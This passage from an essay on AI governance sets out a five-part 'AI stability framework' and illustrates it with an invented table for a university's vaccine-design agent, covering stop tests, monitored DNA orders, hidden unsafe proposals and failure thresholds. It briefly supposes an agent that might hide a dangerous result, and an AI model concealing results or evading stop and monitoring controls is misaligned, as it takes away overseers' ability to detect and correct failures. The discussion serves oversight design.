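Gene editing shows how a widely shared rule can fail when one person ignores it. In 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 the World Health Organization published a framework for governing the technology.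 Its recommendations included a way for people to report unsafe or illegal research.

Amodei similarly argues that "the defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk. But the comparison with He Jiankui's experiment understates the difficulty. He Jiankui announced what he had done, whereas an AI company that lets a model improve itself in private may leave outsiders with nothing to see. His experiment also directly affected a few children, while thousands of people could run a dangerous model within days of its publication.

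### The AI stability framework

The two researchers derive what they call an AI stability framework from these cases. They mean it as an ethical minimum, so countries and companies could do more. The Brighter Side of News lists five parts: constraints specific to each problem, identifiable enforcers, common evaluation standards, signals that a safeguard has failed, and scheduled reassessment.

If the constraints were separate, it would be harder to answer a concern about prices with a containment test. Identifying an enforcer for each constraint would make someone accountable for it. At present, the enforcer is often the company itself. *The Human Utility Factor* found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relied solely on internal review boards for enforcement.

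Common evaluation standards would stop each developer from picking whichever test its own model passes. The problems with perplexity suggest these standards will be hard to write even for a single capability, and harder for something like meaningful review in a hospital.

A failure signal is an event that people agree in advance to treat as evidence that a safeguard is not working. Incident reports are an obvious source. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American think tank AEI. Scheduled reassessment would give officials a date on which to tighten or relax the rules, as the National Institutes of Health did after 1976.

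To see how the parts fit together, imagine a university that uses an AI agent to develop vaccines. The agent designs changes to viruses, orders synthetic DNA and directs laboratory robots overnight. The university is in the middle of a city, and public money pays for the research. A completed framework might look like this, with every rule and number invented for the example:

| Problem | Constraint | Enforcer | Common test | Failure signal | Reassessment |
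|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Any technician can stop the robots, and all DNA orders go through one monitored account | The developer | Unannounced attempts to stop the agent during a task | One failed stop, or an order that nobody can explain within 24 hours | With every new version of the model |
| Access | Only vetted staff may use the agent, and none may use it on listed pathogens | The biosecurity regulator | Testers without clearance try to open an account | One tester gets in | Every six months |
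| Authority | The agent may repeat approved experiments, but a virologist must approve any new change to a virus | The university | The regulator hides 20 unsafe proposals among the real ones | The virologists approve more than one of the 20 | Every year |
| Allocation | Public health services can buy any resulting vaccine at an agreed price, and the project insures its neighbours against an accident | The government | An annual account of who received doses and who paid | The price exceeds the agreed limit | Every two years |

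The table is more useful than a general promise of responsible research because it shows each enforcer what it has to do. But the first row is incomplete. If the developer fails its own stop test, someone else has to find out and be able to shut the laboratory down. As reported, the framework does not specify who that would be. Nor does it specify what should follow any of the signals, and OpenAI let the evaluation continue after it had one on 27 June.

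The two researchers also leave the thresholds open. Suppose the virologists in the third row are a good team that catches 95% of unsafe proposals. By chance alone, they would still approve more than one of the 20 in about 26% of tests, triggering the signal. A poor team that catches 80% would trigger it in about 93% of tests. If the university allowed three mistakes, the good team would trigger the signal in only about 2% of tests, but the poor team would go undetected in about two in five. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether false alarms or missed failures are worse, and the answer should probably differ between a vaccine laboratory and an app that prescribes acne cream.

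Signals are hardest to define for Allocation. Officials can check the vaccine's price, but most of AI's effects on jobs and power have no comparable measure. *The Human Utility Factor* found that no existing framework sets an enforceable quantitative threshold for harm to society and the economy. A crude threshold would be unreliable. If a government had treated 20,000 AI-related layoffs in a month as a failure, Challenger's erratic monthly counts would have reached that threshold in May 2026, fallen short in October and reached it again in November.

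A fixed timetable might also suit AI badly, because the university could review its rules in January and receive a far more capable agent in February. The first row and Amodei's waiting period both avoid this by linking reassessment to each new version. But memory, tools and coordination can make an agent more capable without a new version, so the university would also need to review its rules whenever it gave the agent a new tool or ran many more copies of it.

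The reported framework also leaves out who bears the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's second principle, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Under Amodei's testing proposal, the government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk, which seems to leave more of the burden with the government. Suppose nobody yet has a reliable test of whether the university's agent would hide a dangerous result. If the university must prove that the agent is safe, the robots stay off until someone invents the test, whereas they can run immediately if the regulator must prove that it is dangerous.
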